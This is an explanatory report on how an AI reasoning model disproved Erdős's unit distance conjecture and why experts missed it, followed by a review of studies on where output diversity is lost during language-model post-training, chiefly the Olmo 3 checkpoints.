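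These numbers do well because of their prime factors. If *k* is the product of *t* different primes that each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the distance √*k* occurs in 4 × 2^*t* directions, so each extra prime doubles the number. But the distance also has to fit inside the grid, and *n* points leave room for only about log *n* / log log *n* such primes. The number of pairs comes to about

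*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

for some constant *c*. Since log log *n* keeps growing, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. So for any fixed exponent above 1, say 1.001, every large enough set of *n* points should have fewer than *n*^1.001 pairs at distance 1. The conjecture is false if, for some fixed exponent *c* above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^*c* such pairs.

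### How the model's construction works

The grid can be described using Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². With *t* primes that split this way, choosing which factor of each pair goes in the numerator gives 2^*t* different steps of length 1.

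Erdős's method gets more steps by using more primes. The primes become larger, so the grid has to become finer, which cancels most of the gain. The model's proof, published and explained in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, keeps the same *t* primes and changes the number system. It uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations. In a suitable field, each of the *t* primes splits into *f* mirror-image pairs instead of one, where *f* can be arbitrarily large, and this gives 2^(*tf*) choices.

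Not every choice corresponds to a number in the field. The choices fall into classes, and only choices in the same class can be combined into steps of length 1. If there are at most *H*^*f* classes, some class contains at least 2^(*tf*)/*H*^*f* choices. The construction works if *H* is smaller than 2^*t*, because the number of steps still grows exponentially with *f*.

These numbers form a regular lattice in a space with 2*f* dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded window and projects them onto a plane, like a shadow. Every step still has length 1 in the shadow, and no two points land on the same spot. The number of points *n* is at most e^(*Bf*) for some constant *B*, while the number of pairs per point is at least

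½ e^(γ*f*/2), where γ = *t* log 2 − log *H*

The number of points, *n*, and the number of pairs per point both grow exponentially with *f*, so the number of pairs per point is at least a fixed positive power of *n*. For example, if each increase of 1 in *f* multiplied the points by 1,000 and the pairs per point by 1.1, the pairs per point would grow like *n*^0.0138, since log 1.1 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.0138. Under the conjecture, the pairs per point cannot grow as fast as any fixed positive power of *n*.

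The remaining task is to show that suitable fields exist for arbitrarily large *f*, with the same primes splitting completely and *H* staying bounded. The model did this with infinite class field towers, sequences of ever larger number fields that algebraic number theorists have studied since the 1960s.

### The size of the improvement

The model proved that some exponent above 1 works but didn't calculate one. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and gets an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) tightens every step and raises the exponent to 1.014114.

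| | Pairs at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| Points in a line | *n* − 1 |
| Square grid, neighbours | about 2*n* |
| Erdős's rescaled grid | about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) |
| Sawin's version of the new construction | more than *n*^1.014, for arbitrarily large *n* |
| Upper limit, proved in 1984 | a constant times *n*^(4/3) |

An extra factor of *n*^0.014 grows very slowly. Leaving constants aside, when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, the factor is only 10^1.4, or about 25.

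At that size, Erdős's grid still gives far more unit distances. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* puts the grid's constant *c* at about log 2, or 0.69. For *n* = 10¹⁰⁰, log log *n* is about 5.4, so the grid's extra exponent is about 0.13, which is a factor of trillions. That exponent drops below 0.014 only when log log *n* passes 0.69/0.014, or about 49.5, and by then *n* has roughly 10²¹ digits. The model disproved a general statement about all large *n* that mathematicians had believed for 80 years, but it didn't find a better arrangement for any number of dots that a person could draw.

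### What OpenAI asked the model

OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May and described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The prompt, written by another AI, defined the problem and said that a complete solution "must prove exactly one of the following", an affirmative or a negative resolution. It also ruled out partial progress, so the model couldn't get credit for a cautious step towards the answer experts expected.

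The prompt didn't mention that the problem was unsolved, which may have helped. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, tried the earlier GPT-5.2 on similar problems. It made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts as if the problem were easier. A problem's reputation may therefore hinder even a model that can disagree with experts.

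The model's answer also went further than the prompt required. The prompt used a sharper form of the conjecture, with the bound *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. Beating that bound for every *C* would have been enough to disprove it. The model reached a fixed power of *n* with an exponent greater than 1, which also refuted the weaker, better-known form.

### What experts believed

Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI, write that "perhaps most experts believed the conjecture". Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, recalls in the same paper that he had thought about the problem a little but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A related conjecture that would have followed from this one had turned out to be true, and he took that as a sign that this one would too. Researchers had also proved that a similar bound holds for most other ways of measuring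 distance in the plane. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website erdosproblems.com, told The Indian Express, "Like most people, I was expecting a proof" (*AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*).

These recollections date from after the disproof, but there is earlier evidence of the same belief. Erdős published the conjecture and stood by it, although he offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Bloom put the problem on a list of his ten favourites in April 2026, a month before the announcement, and did not expect a solution soon.

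Belief in the conjecture was common among people who work on this kind of geometry. The specialists who had the right tools to disprove it often had no opinion. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, had never heard of the problem. She thinks the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but that nobody had reason to do so while the conjecture seemed true. If she is right, the consensus was one of the main obstacles to finding a counterexample.

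One exception was Jacob Tsimerman, another author, who had briefly tried to construct a counterexample and given up. But the belief version of the claim doesn't require experts to be unanimous, and most specialists had accepted the conjecture for decades, which is about as clear a consensus as an open problem can have.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

An AI grading system first rated the model's answer as probably correct. OpenAI's researchers then examined it, rewrote it with AI help and sent a draft to outside mathematicians. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the number theory, writes that it didn't take him long to be convinced. Alon and colleagues later wrote their own proof, which takes only a few pages and uses a simpler tower of fields. Sawin's paper proves a stronger result by the same basic strategy.

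There are also two formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents one with 14,831 lines and compares it with an independent version of about 33,000 lines. Both assume the same two older theorems without proof. Software can't verify that a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original question, but the unit distance problem is simple enough for people to check this easily.

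Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, but OpenAI's proof paper prints what it calls the model's final answer, word for word. Outsiders have not seen the model's raw working, since OpenAI released only a rewritten summary. This makes it harder to judge how the model found the proof, but not whether the proof is correct. בליזובסקי (2026), in *בינה מלאכותית ובעיות המתמטיקה של ארדוש*, reported in October that the year's leading AI results in mathematics had not yet passed peer review at a journal. This proof, however, has been checked more strictly than most published papers, through formal versions and by nine named mathematicians.

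The result therefore refutes the belief version of the claim. It also refutes the single-output version, because the answer was unusual and a proof confirms it. Leakage can't explain the answer, since nobody had found a counterexample for the model to copy.

### Why reward for checkable answers can favour an unpopular one

A base model that faithfully reproduces expert opinion also reproduces the experts' mistakes. Reasoning models are further trained with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* described in 2024. This training need not depend on opinion, because the reward can come from a checker that tests whether an answer is correct, regardless of how popular the answer is.

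Suppose that a model makes 10,000 attempts at a false conjecture. It mostly follows expert opinion, so it tries to prove the conjecture 9,500 times and to disprove it 500 times. None of the attempted proofs can succeed. If one in 100 of the attempted disproofs succeeds, the checker rewards five attempts, all disproofs. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those five, even though they went against its usual approach. With a true conjecture, the same checker would reward only proofs, so this kind of training doesn't teach a model to disagree with experts regardless of the truth.

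For the mechanism to work, the model has to try the unpopular answer at least occasionally, because the checker can only reward answers the model produces. This is one reason it matters that pretraining preserves minority views. The checker also has to be reliable. If the reward came from human judges who believed the conjecture, they might mark down a correct disproof, and training would push the model back towards the consensus. Even with a reliable checker, reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers.

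OpenAI hasn't said in detail how it trained this model, so the link between reward and this proof is an inference. Presumably nobody had rewarded the model for solving this problem before, but a habit of pursuing whatever might work could carry over from its training. The AI grading system also favoured correct answers over popular ones when selecting outputs for people to review.

The summary of the model's working fits this explanation. The model considers both possible answers and tries many constructions, including hypercubes, roots of unity and repeated copies of a smaller arrangement, dropping each one when the numbers don't work out. It keeps returning to the classical grid as the standard to beat, and the summary eventually includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, a number theorist who commented in the companion paper, noticed that most of the working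 tries to build a counterexample. He suggests this may reflect good intuition, a willingness to take long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. We can't tell from a single problem which of these mattered. A model that always looked for counterexamples would have started in the right direction here, but would have wasted its time on every true conjecture. Even if the model chose the right direction by luck, it still had to find a proof.

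### Did the model only combine known tools?

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The class field towers were decades old, and other researchers had used them to build codes and dense sphere packings. The argument about classes resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Wood criticises the model's paper for not citing some of this earlier work, which a human author who knew it would have had to credit.

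Gowers proposes measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this disproof, his hints start with looking for a counterexample and end with trying number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the list is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 proof of Erdős's related distance conjecture.

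But the approach is easier to see in hindsight. Sawin explains why someone who started on it would probably have stopped. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other number field and let the set of points grow. Every such field gives the same bound Erdős already had, so there is no hint that a larger field would help. The bound improves only when the field keeps growing and the primes stay fixed. Tsimerman had tried fields of limited size but found the idea of letting the size increase too daunting to pursue.

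The objection is correct that the proof used known tools, but the result still contradicts the thesis. A model that could only repeat the majority view would have repeated Erdős's conjecture and the usual reasons for believing it. The number theory was in the literature, but its use to settle this question in geometry was not, and most people who had considered the question expected the opposite answer. Human mathematicians also prove many theorems by applying known tools to new problems.

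The method has since helped mathematicians with another problem. According to Spektrum's *KI als Inspiration*, Bloom saw the model's solution and wondered whether it would also work on the sum-product problem, which asks how small both lists of results can be when one adds or multiplies every pair of numbers in a set. He and three colleagues found a set of real numbers for which both lists are smaller than Erdős had conjectured. A model that only averaged existing opinion would be unlikely to give experts a new method.

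The disproof doesn't show that a model can develop new theory. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought proving it would have needed a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

### How many problems did the model fail to solve?

OpenAI says it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but doesn't say how many there were or how many attempts it made. It measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it knew one of them had succeeded. Wood points out that the announcement also leaves out all the times an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong.

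This gap would be fatal for many kinds of evidence. If 1,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all ten right, and an observer who hears only about that person will be badly misled. But a proof is just as valid if 10,000 failed attempts came before it, so one verified case is enough to refute the belief version. The missing numbers are needed to work out how often a model succeeds.

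Other sources suggest that success was rare. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of attempts that put the success rate at 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on easier problems. Quanta Magazine describes two projects at Google DeepMind. One went through 700 problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. The other solved nine of 353, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In *Understanding LLM Math Capabilities via Search*, Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro solves minor open problems in a single attempt 0.4 per cent of the time. He also calculates that the unit distance solution cost less than $100, so a company could afford many failures.

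The research organisation Epoch AI has since introduced a fairer test. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) describes the test as a way to make the informal use of Erdős problems more rigorous. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each problem in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four AIs tested solved none.

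Astra had only two successes, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. The result also depends on the budget. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting anyone's solutions, with or without AI. These efforts had no fixed limit on money or attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the official runs, but they show that many of the problems could be solved.

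The set could also provide a rate for the belief version. Fifty-one problems were still open at the end of October. If specialists recorded now which way they expect each of them to turn out, later solutions would show how often models prove the specialists wrong, which would be more informative than one famous success.

Some further evidence suggests that the May result was not unique to one system. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos also disproved the conjecture, often by a different route. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves a weaker bound. It refutes the sharper form of the conjecture but not the *n*^(1 + o(1)) form, because its exponent still tends to 1. All this happened after OpenAI had announced the correct answer, and Gowers's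 list of hints implies that knowing the conjecture is false is a large part of the help an expert would need.

In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they include counterexamples that settle two more Erdős problems, with Lean proofs but no peer review. They are further evidence that models can find counterexamples, but they count against the belief version of the claim only if experts had expected the opposite answers.

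### Why Erdős problems suit models

Erdős posed thousands of questions, so even a low success rate produces some solutions. Most of his questions are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. They range from minor puzzles that few people have studied to famous problems like this one, so a model of almost any ability can solve some of them. Bloom's website made the problems much easier to use, because he collected them from scattered papers and worked out what the unclear ones meant. In 2025, OpenAI had to retract a claim about some of these problems after the solutions turned out to be in the literature already.

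Models are also better placed than people to pursue long approaches that may fail. Bloom lists what a human would have needed to find the counterexample: a serious interest in the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, a belief that other number fields were worth weeks of effort, and a good knowledge of class field theory. Few people would meet all four conditions. A model is trained on text about both discrete geometry and number theory, and little is lost if it tries an approach that would take a human a week and the approach fails.

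These advantages don't weaken the counterexample, but they make Erdős problems unrepresentative of the questions on which people might want a model to challenge received opinion. A typical question in medicine or politics has no exact statement, and nobody can settle it with a single construction.

### Similar cases outside mathematics

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised Astra's results but warned against generalising from them. Mathematics gives a model right-or-wrong feedback and an endless supply of practice problems, while cancer research and military strategy do not. Without a reliable checker, developers cannot reward a model for being right when most people are wrong, and users cannot identify those cases.

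Checking AI-written work has become a burden even in mathematics. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the necessary training now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Many fields have no tool like Lean to check such claims, so a correct but unpopular answer could easily be lost among wrong ones.

The other tests of language models have not produced an equally clear case outside mathematics. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a forecasting system, but there was no firm expert consensus for it to contradict. Other models found training methods by experiment, but no expert had said those methods would fail.

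The closest parallel is still AlphaGo's Move 37. AlphaGo's reward also didn't depend on expert opinion, only on whether it won the game. Similar results are most likely in software and some laboratory work, because they also allow fast, objective tests. In medicine or economics, a trial can take years, and until it ends, a model that correctly disagrees with the consensus looks the same as one that is wrong.

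## Output diversity before and after post-training in the Olmo 3 models

Different companies' models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Finding out which stage of training is responsible requires copies of one model saved at every stage. The Allen Institute for AI has released such copies, called checkpoints, for its Olmo 3 models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of them on 15 tasks. The base model's answers varied far more than those of the finished assistants. This counts against the necessity version of the claim, that next-token prediction itself causes consensus-shaped output.

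### Three routes from one base model

All 13 models have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model, which was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text. The developers then used up to three kinds of post-training.

Like pretraining, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token. It differs mainly in its data, which consists of example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

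The Think route produces a reasoning model. It starts with fine-tuning on 2.3 million examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning.

The Instruct route produces a model that answers without written reasoning. It has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples come from more sources, including three versions of GPT. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model.

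The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in what the training rewards (such as maths or code) and how long the training lasts.

The tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only final answers.

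### Measuring the variety of 16 answers

The main measure is the average distance between pairs of answers, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. To calculate it for *K* answers, one puts all the similarities in a *K* × *K* table, divides by *K*, finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ*ₖ*, and takes

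exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λ*ₖ* log λ*ₖ*))

Suppose a model writes four metaphors about time, and two metaphors have a similarity of 1 if they express the same idea and 0 if they don't. If three metaphors compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, three of the six pairs match, so the average distance is 0.5. The similarity matrix divided by four has eigenvalues ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, which give a Vendi score of about 1.75.

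| Four metaphors | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivers | 0 | 1 |
| Three rivers, one thief | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two rivers, two thieves | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four different ideas | 1 | 4 |

Answers to the same prompt are always somewhat related, so their Vendi score is much lower than the number of ideas they express. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7. If every pair among 16 answers with different ideas had that similarity, their Vendi score would be only about 3.9. Vendi scores are therefore better for comparing sets of answers than for counting ideas, though this figure is only a rough guide because embedding models differ.

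### Where the variety disappeared

The table shows how much average distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | not used |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

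The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model, but Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. That model had only 38 per cent of the base model's variety left, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised that to 62 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because two teacher models supply a narrower range of responses than many sources do.

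That is plausible, but the Olmo comparison can't establish it, because the two routes also differ in their starting point and in whether the examples include reasoning. Nobody trained versions that differed only in the number of teachers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of topic variety directly by fine-tuning models of 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories.

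In the Think route, output variety fell most during next-token prediction on much narrower data than before. The argument from log loss predicts this, since the model learns to match the spread of its data. The training objective is therefore not to blame for the loss of variety.

The Olmo results may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about which stage of post-training reduces output diversity. Karouzos and colleagues recount that one group blamed supervised fine-tuning, another preference training, and a third the reward stage. In Olmo 3, preference training removed little diversity from the Think model, which had little left by then, and much more from the Instruct model.

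### Why RL-Zero kept 93 per cent

The RL-Zero models seem to have avoided losing variety, but most of them also learned little, and a model that has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61 per cent right on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model.

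One RL-Zero model improved a great deal after longer training with rewards for working code. Its success rate on HumanEval, a programming test, reached 66.5 per cent, and its answers were slightly more varied overall than the base model's. But the average distance between its correct programs was only 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model, so most of its variety involved programs that didn't work.

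### Why the loss may be smaller than 62 per cent

The percentages depend heavily on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Averaging their results over the 12 tasks it covers gives a diversity loss of only 9 per cent for the final Think model and 16 per cent for Instruct. This measure has a different scale and crudely matches sentences by their position in the text, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the assistants' answers may differ more in what they claim than the embedding results suggest.

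The choice of temperature probably exaggerates the loss too. Using 0.6 for every model looks fair, but a low temperature has more effect on a model that already favours one answer. Suppose that a base model divides its answers 60/40 between two ideas, and an assistant divides them 90/10. At a temperature of 0.6, these become about 66/34 and 97.5/2.5:

| | Chance that two answers differ, temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 |
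|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48% | 45% |
| Assistant | 18% | 5% |

In this example, the assistant has 38 per cent of the base model's variety at a temperature of 1 but only 11 per cent at 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues tried a higher temperature only on the base model, so they did not measure how much variety the Olmo assistants would regain.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

Some of the lost variety was worthless. For example, a base model might give five different wrong answers to a sum, while an assistant always gives the right one.

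To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured the average distance both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. The distance among correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the loss was therefore narrowing among correct answers.

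Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat different shares: 83 per cent for following precise instructions, 57 to 64 per cent for maths, 38 per cent for the programming test MBPP and under 10 per cent for HumanEval. They must have calculated them differently, since dividing the average drops for Think, as above, gives about 65 per cent for MBPP. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable, because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6 per cent in one table and 18 per cent in another, and at either accuracy few problems have two correct programs to compare.

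Narrowing among correct answers can also be harmless, since most school maths problems have one obvious method. But it makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent, because its mistakes were scattered and the correct answer usually came up most often. For Think, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent. Given 16 attempts at each problem, every model solved at least 94 per cent of them, so post-training mainly made the model more reliable at problems the base model could already solve.

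The results on TruthfulQA are more relevant to the regression-to-the-mean thesis. This test asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The base model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 28.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 19.3 per cent for Think and 19.6 per cent for Instruct. Post-training apparently removed some correct minority answers and left the popular mistake. But all the models got only 8 to 10 per cent correct on the first attempt, so the marking may have been too strict to measure their knowledge accurately.

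### Better stories that are more alike

The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. The base model's stories had an average Vendi score of 6.9, compared with 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet the Think and Instruct models' stories won over 97 per cent of comparisons with the base model's. RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

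The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge was GPT-4.1-mini rather than a human reader, and a base model is a weak comparison because it hasn't been trained to follow requests. The judge also compared stories in pairs, so writing much the same story 16 times didn't count against a model. Someone who wants one story is probably still better off with the assistant. The loss of diversity matters to someone who wants a choice of 16 stories, or to an editor who receives stories from 16 people using the same assistant.

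Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, found a similar trade-off in another family of models. They sampled ten answers to each open-ended request and grouped those with equivalent meanings. The base version of Llama-3-8B averaged 8.13 groups and its assistant version 2.58. A separate model scored the quality of the base version's answers at 1.28 and the assistant version's at 7.62, so some of the base version's eight or so groups must have contained poor answers.

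### Larger assistants are less varied

Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models are much smaller than leading commercial systems, and larger models might lose less diversity in post-training. Springer and colleagues tested this on two families, Qwen2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with up to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began with "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled eight features of each story, such as the genre, the setting and the main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

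As model size increased, stories became more varied in base models but less varied in assistants, so the gap between the two widened. Springer and colleagues credit the first report of the decline in assistants to NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of whether models can produce distinct, valid answers.

Their explanation is that a larger model fits its post-training data more closely, including its narrowness. In support of this, their own training runs showed that models wrote less varied stories when they fitted the post-training data better or had trained on more examples. If the explanation is right, the Olmo study probably understates the problem in larger models. But developers have changed their post-training since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 appeared in 2024, so current systems may not follow the same trend.

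This finding also counts against Xie and Xie's argument that models lose variance because they have too few parameters. A shortage of parameters should reduce variance most in the smallest assistants, but their output was the most varied.

### A comparison with human reviews

Neither the Olmo study nor the one by Springer and colleagues included human writers, so they can't show whether base models' writing is as varied as people's. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models with people in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews each, and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which with ten reviews means that all ten were positive.

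| Reviews by | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Only the base model came close to the human figure. Wu and colleagues attribute the assistants' gap to training on human preferences in particular, since people tend to like positive text. However, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

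The measure also magnifies the differences. If each review had a 70 per cent chance of being positive, all ten reviews would be positive for about 2.8 per cent of books. With a 98 per cent chance, all ten would be positive for about 82 per cent. The rise from 70 to 98 per cent is still large, and it is very close to what the thesis describes, since the assistants turn a positive majority in people's reviews into near-unanimity.

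In a second test, Wu and colleagues compared human and model solutions to 100 easy programming problems. Solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution, and more efficient. But the models' correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than people's correct solutions did.

Both tests compare one model's repeated answers with answers from many people, as the word-list comparison on the Divergent Association Task does, so they don't show that a model is more repetitive than a single person would be. Wu and colleagues also had to guess which human texts were in the training data, because developers rarely publish it.

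### Reinforcement learning and the range of solutions

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that a reasoning model can reach a correct but unpopular answer. Reinforcement learning may have helped, but it can also make a model stop trying approaches that rarely succeed.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30 per cent of its attempts and a hard one in 2 per cent. Training raises its success rate on the easy problem to 95 per cent but lowers its rate on the hard one to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 47.5 per cent. But the trained model will never solve the hard problem, while the base model will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. The base model's chance of failing the hard one every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6 per cent.

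Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, as described in later papers such as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Reinforcement learning improved results on a single attempt, but base models did better when both had many attempts. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), only the trained model could solve some problems in two maths tests, but these made up at most 1 per cent of the total, even with up to 1,024 attempts. One of the tests was AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the base models' successes there may have been lucky guesses.

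*What Outcome RL Buys* also describes a likely cause. During training, the model makes only a small group of attempts at each problem. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each group has eight, about 85 per cent of the groups (0.98⁸) will contain no success to reward. Meanwhile, training strengthens whatever works on easier problems.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, removed the problem of lucky guesses by using Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Researchers can list every solution and group them by their first step. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of solutions that small Qwen models found by up to 67 per cent. The share halved even on puzzles that the models could solve throughout training, so they still found an answer, but in fewer ways.

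Variety fell most at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li found the same early narrowing on six maths tests with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. However, models that had supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning kept more variety in their first steps, so narrowing is common in this kind of training but not inevitable.

### Prompts and settings that restore some variety

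Users can try to get more varied output by changing the prompt. Springer and colleagues asked assistants to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one reply. The second method resembles Verbalized Sampling and helped more, but neither matched the base models' variety. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat to review each book in the voice of a particular person. The share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent, still far above the 2.8 per cent for human reviews.

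Raising the temperature soon makes the text less coherent. At a temperature of 1.5 with no limit on unlikely tokens, only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews passed Wu and colleagues' coherence check.

Karouzos and colleagues report that switching off the Think models' written reasoning recovered no variety on any task, but their figures show a recovery for summaries. On Reddit posts, the average distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. But the summaries got worse. The share that GPT-4.1-mini preferred to a reference summary fell from 38 to 13 per cent for the Reddit posts and from 98 to 50 per cent for the news articles. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have come from bad summaries. Most other tasks showed little recovery.

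### Methods that change the model

Springer and colleagues propose a method that separates what a text is about from how well the model writes it. During pretraining, short tags in front of each passage describe its content, such as its topic, location and people. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text, and so learns a wide range of subjects. The examples in supervised fine-tuning also include tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It therefore learns to write better responses without becoming more likely to choose the subjects in the fine-tuning data. When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then a response that fits them.

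Stories from a standard base model with 2.5 billion parameters had an entropy of 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the new method gave 8.30, closing about 85 per cent of the gap. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same, at 62.3 per cent with the new method and 62.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. One of the new method's sample stories is set in Baghdad, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned model wrote about a girl called Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean.

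This is strong evidence that an assistant doesn't have to lose most of its base model's variety. But Springer and colleagues tested only small models, and only with supervised fine-tuning, so preference training might still remove the variety later, as it did in the Instruct route. Developers would also have to repeat pretraining with tags, because adding them only during fine-tuning helped much less.

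Wang and colleagues offer a method that needs no retraining, for anyone with both the base model and the assistant. Software switches between the two models as they write a single answer. In one version, the base model chooses the next word when no single word has a high probability, since several continuations are then plausible, and the assistant handles punctuation or grammatical words such as "and". They report a 21.3 per cent improvement on a combined measure of variety and quality over the best existing methods that also need no retraining, and human ratings supported the result. Users of most commercial assistants can't use this method because the developers don't release the base models.

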